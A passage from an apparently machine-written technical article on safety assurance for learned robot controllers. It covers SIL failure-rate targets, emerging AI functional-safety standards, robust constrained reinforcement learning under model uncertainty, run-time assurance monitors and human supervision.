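| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Running many robots in parallel shortens the time needed to demonstrate a safety integrity level (SIL). A thousand identical robots would need about 12 days for SIL 1 but more than three years for SIL 3, with no dangerous failure and no change to the policy during that time. Operating hours alone are not enough to meet a SIL, because the standard also prescribes how engineers must specify, design and check the system.

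These targets are far stricter than the constraints common in reinforcement learning. A robot that runs ten-second episodes continuously completes 360 of them per hour. If it violates a constraint in one episode out of 1,000, it does so about once every three hours. If every violation is dangerous, that is 36,000 times the highest failure rate allowed at SIL 1. To meet SIL 1, the robot could violate the constraint in at most one episode in 36 million.

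The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its replacement, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), is in its final stages, and voting on the first part is due to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the publication date.

The new edition handles artificial intelligence by sorting software into classes. Engineers can develop and review class I software with existing functional-safety methods. Class II requires additional methods, and no adequate set of methods is known for class III. According to the draft scope published by the British standards body BSI, the standard applies to class I, and to class II only when combined with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A large neural-network policy is hard to place in class I because engineers cannot review its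 weights line by line as they would ordinary code.

That further specification is unfinished, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of its third part in April 2026. An earlier ISO/IEC technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes two designs. In one, the learned component performs the safety function. In the other, a conventional safety function protects people from equipment that a learned component controls. A robot with a separate emergency brake follows the second design, so the brake needs the safety integrity level but the policy may not.

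### Rules for road vehicles and aircraft

Failure rates describe how often components break, but a learned policy can cause an accident while every part works as designed, for example because its training never included a wet floor. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from inadequate specifications or performance limits rather than faults. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which ISO listed for revision in February 2026, adds guidance on machine learning. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, but it does not detail particular methods. A manufacturer that relies on constrained training therefore has to work out for itself which claim a convergence theorem supports.

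Aviation does not yet have rules for reinforcement learning, but it is getting closer. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications* found that existing regulations gave no adequate way to show compliance, and proposed its own requirements. In June 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning for the first time, along with advanced automation that may operate without a human present. The comment period closed on 12 August.

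A separate proposal from November 2025 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that these cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA intends to extend them to reinforcement learning later. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still described both texts as proposals.

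The same paper lists the evidence that a regulator might request, including the limits within which the system may operate, validation in normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, and a way to detect declining performance after deployment. A theorem about expected cost covers at most the first two, and only if its starting states and transition probabilities match the declared operating conditions.

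EASA's November proposal responds to the duties that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets for high-risk systems. These duties include an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The Act does not set a permissible failure rate, so the developer has to argue for one. It entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases.

### Changed dynamics

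Every theorem about expected cost applies to particular transition probabilities. For a policy trained in simulation, these are the simulator's, which may differ from the real ones. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, 2025) reports tests of a learned controller that had to maintain a minimum separation. The controller succeeded in 100% of tests under baseline conditions, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. Adding wind to the training raised the last figure to 95%, but this protects only against the disturbance the engineers anticipated.

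Developers often randomize friction, delays and other conditions during training, as in the humanoid and drone experiments described earlier. An expected-cost constraint then limits the average cost across these conditions. If a robot has a cost of 10 in calm air and 100 in strong wind, and a tenth of the training episodes are windy, the average is 19. The policy satisfies a limit of 25, even though its cost in strong wind is four times that limit.

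Robust constrained reinforcement learning replaces this average with the worst case. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define an *uncertainty set*, a collection U of possible transition probabilities, and require the constraint to hold for all of them. In terms of cost, the requirement is

C(π, P) ≤ d  for every P in U.

One method looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Its motivating example is a drone whose battery runs out because the real environment differs from its training environment.

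One of their uncertainty sets is the *contamination model*. At each step, the next state follows the simulator with probability 1 − u, and an opponent chooses it with probability u. To see what this protection costs, suppose that a robot never touches anything in the simulator, but that there is one state in which it stays stuck against an obstacle forever, at a cost of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, being stuck has a discounted cost of 100. The worst-case cost V from any other state satisfies

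V = 0.99 · [ (1 − u)·V + u·100 ],

and therefore V = 99u/(0.01 + 0.99u).

| Share of steps under the opponent's control (u) | Worst-case discounted cost |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 9.0 |
| 0.3% | 22.9 |
| 1% | 49.7 |

This robot's behaviour is perfect in the simulator, so no policy can do better. Once u exceeds about 0.34%, no policy meets a limit of 25. Even at 0.1%, the Slater margin falls from 25 to 16. Wang and colleagues have to assume that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin ζ under the worst dynamics. They then prove that the optimal multiplier is at most 2/(ζ(1 − γ)). In this example, the smaller margin raises that bound from 8 to 12.5.

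The shape of the uncertainty set matters as much as its size. The contamination model allows the opponent to move the robot instantly from an open hall to a corner, which no physical disturbance could do, yet it excludes a small, permanent change. Suppose that braking always lowers the speed by 0.2 m/s per step on a dry floor and by 0.1 m/s on a wet one. Because these outcomes never coincide, the set includes the wet floor only if u is 1, in which case it includes every possible transition. A range of friction values would describe this hazard much better. But the framework treats the uncertainty in each state and action separately, so the opponent could choose a new friction value at every step. The guarantee would still hold for a floor with constant friction, but the controller would be more cautious than necessary.

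Some of the theory behind multiplier methods also does not carry over to the robust setting. The worst dynamics for cost may differ from the worst for reward, as when a headwind drains a drone's battery but a tailwind makes it overshoot its target. The Lagrangian is then no longer the value of a single combined reward. Wang and colleagues also construct an example in which the policies' worst-case occupation measures do not form a convex set, so the usual proof of a zero duality gap fails.

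The robust algorithm provably converges to a stationary point, and the resulting policy is feasible for the whole uncertainty set, though it may achieve less reward than the best robust policy. Two earlier methods lacked these guarantees because they estimated the worst case but then applied an ordinary policy gradient, which ignores that the worst case changes with the policy. The algorithm also has a model-free version for the contamination model.

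Robust training is therefore worthwhile if the designer can state how far the real system may differ from the simulator. The theorem assumes this range, and only measurements on the real system can support it.

### Missing hazards and hidden states

A constraint limits only what its cost signal measures. Imrie and colleagues point out that their vehicle might learn to drive in reverse all the time, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. None of the three requirements rules this out, so a policy could be proven to satisfy all three and still ruin the load. Tightening the limit would not help, and a tighter limit on collisions could make matters worse if the policy avoided them by braking hard enough to throw the goods off.

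A test that records only collisions and time in unsafe zones misses other hazards, and a shield whose model omits the load misses hazards that the load creates. The best remedy that Imrie and colleagues offer is to examine the complete delivery, including the tasks before and after the drive, and to log the sequence of actions before each failure. This can reveal an unlisted hazard, but it doesn't ensure that the list is then complete.

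The vehicle's policy also lacks information that two of the requirements depend on. It receives 48 distance readings, 16 each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle, but not the remaining energy or the number of steps already spent in unsafe zones. After 19 steps in unsafe zones, it would therefore react to the next one just as it would after none.

Theorems about CMDPs usually assume that the policy observes the full state. In this case, the designer can easily restore that assumption by adding two counters to the policy's input. Floor friction, a worn brake or a person behind a door are harder to add because there may be no sensor that measures them. Faulty sensor readings cause similar problems, as GS and colleagues showed in their tests with sensor noise.

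A critic's estimate of future reward may fail as a warning signal when the input data are wrong. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case about an operational trial, a frozen policy uses live radar and flight-plan data to recommend clearances to a human controller, and the critic's estimate serves as a real-time signal of confidence. The estimate uses the same data as the policy, so if the radar has lost an aircraft, the data show less traffic than there is, and the estimate may indicate high confidence when a warning is most needed. A separate check on the quality of the data would be more useful.

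Direct testing handles hidden states better than the theorems do, provided those states occur in the tests as often as in real use.

### Run-time assurance and human supervision

Engineers often handle these gaps with *run-time assurance*, in which a simple, trusted monitor checks a complex controller and switches to a trusted backup when necessary. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes this arrangement. A safety filter is one form of run-time assurance. The developer has to verify the monitor and the backup, and the monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to recover the system.

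Well-known trials of learned controllers have used several kinds of protection separate from the controller itself. When Google gave a learned system direct control of data-centre cooling in 2018, a local control system checked each instruction against its own limits, and operators could leave the automatic mode at any time. In experiments that DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center published in 2022, a learned policy controlled the magnetic coils of a tokamak, an experimental fusion device. During training, the simulator ended episodes that reached certain physical limits, so the policy learned to avoid them. In the experiments, a conventional controller formed each plasma before handing over to the policy. In flight tests of the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in 2022 and 2023, safety pilots on board could switch off the learned controller.

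The tokamak policy learned some limits through training, so learned limits and external safeguards can complement each other. But the local checks in the data centre and the pilots in the aircraft would have worked equally well with a policy trained by any other method. These trials therefore support layered protection but provide little evidence about constrained reinforcement learning.

Human supervision is the hardest of these safeguards to assess. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and lists training, alerts, override and recovery as parts of a workable role. Reaction time also limits what a supervisor can do. If a robot moves at 2 m/s and its supervisor needs one second to react, the supervisor cannot prevent a collision with anything less than 2 metres away, even if the robot could stop instantly. An air traffic controller who approves each clearance before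 a pilot receives it has a more realistic task because nothing happens until the controller decides, but the controller still has to notice a bad recommendation among many good ones.

### Whether deployment requires a guarantee

Some engineers accept a learned controller without any theorem about its training if it has strong test results and an independent safeguard. The safeguard reduces the testing needed to support a low accident rate. Suppose the policy causes a dangerous situation at most once in 10,000 hours, and a separate emergency brake fails in at most one in 100 such situations. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens at most once in a million hours. Testing the policy takes about 30,000 hours without a dangerous situation, and testing the brake takes 299 successful stops. Testing the combination as a single system would take three million hours without an accident.

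EASA applies a related principle to AI tools that aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the policy and the brake fail independently. A wet floor can cause the policy to misjudge a turn and also prevent the brake from stopping the robot in time. If a tenth of the dangerous situations occur on wet floors and the brake always fails there, accidents are about ten times as frequent as calculated. The 299 stops would reveal this only if they included wet floors in realistic proportion.

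Others hold that testing cannot rule out rare catastrophes, and the SIL table supports this view. At the stricter levels, no developer can collect enough failure-free hours before release, and each retraining resets the count. The concern also grows with fleet size. If 10,000 vehicles each run for 2,000 hours a year, a rate of one fatal failure per million hours means 20 fatal accidents a year.

This argument is convincing against relying on tests alone, but it does not show that a guarantee from constrained training would be enough. The available theorems bound only an expected cost, often too loosely to be useful, and they assume that the dynamics, the cost signal and the observations are right. Rare catastrophes tend to come from errors in these assumptions. A proof about a braking rule, together with measurements of the brakes under the worst permitted conditions, is much closer to the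 evidence that the sceptics want.

Tests with independent safeguards suit systems that change slowly and have a safe state to fall back on. A data centre warms up over minutes, so a conventional controller has time to take over, and a warehouse robot can usually stop. The case for a proof is strongest where failure kills people, happens too fast for a human to intervene, and the system has no safe way to stop, as with an aircraft close to the ground. The backup controller then has to keep the aircraft flying, so it needs its own proof or an established record. If the developer has neither, the remaining option is to give the policy less authority, for example by limiting it to recommendations or by capping a robot's speed so that a collision does no harm.
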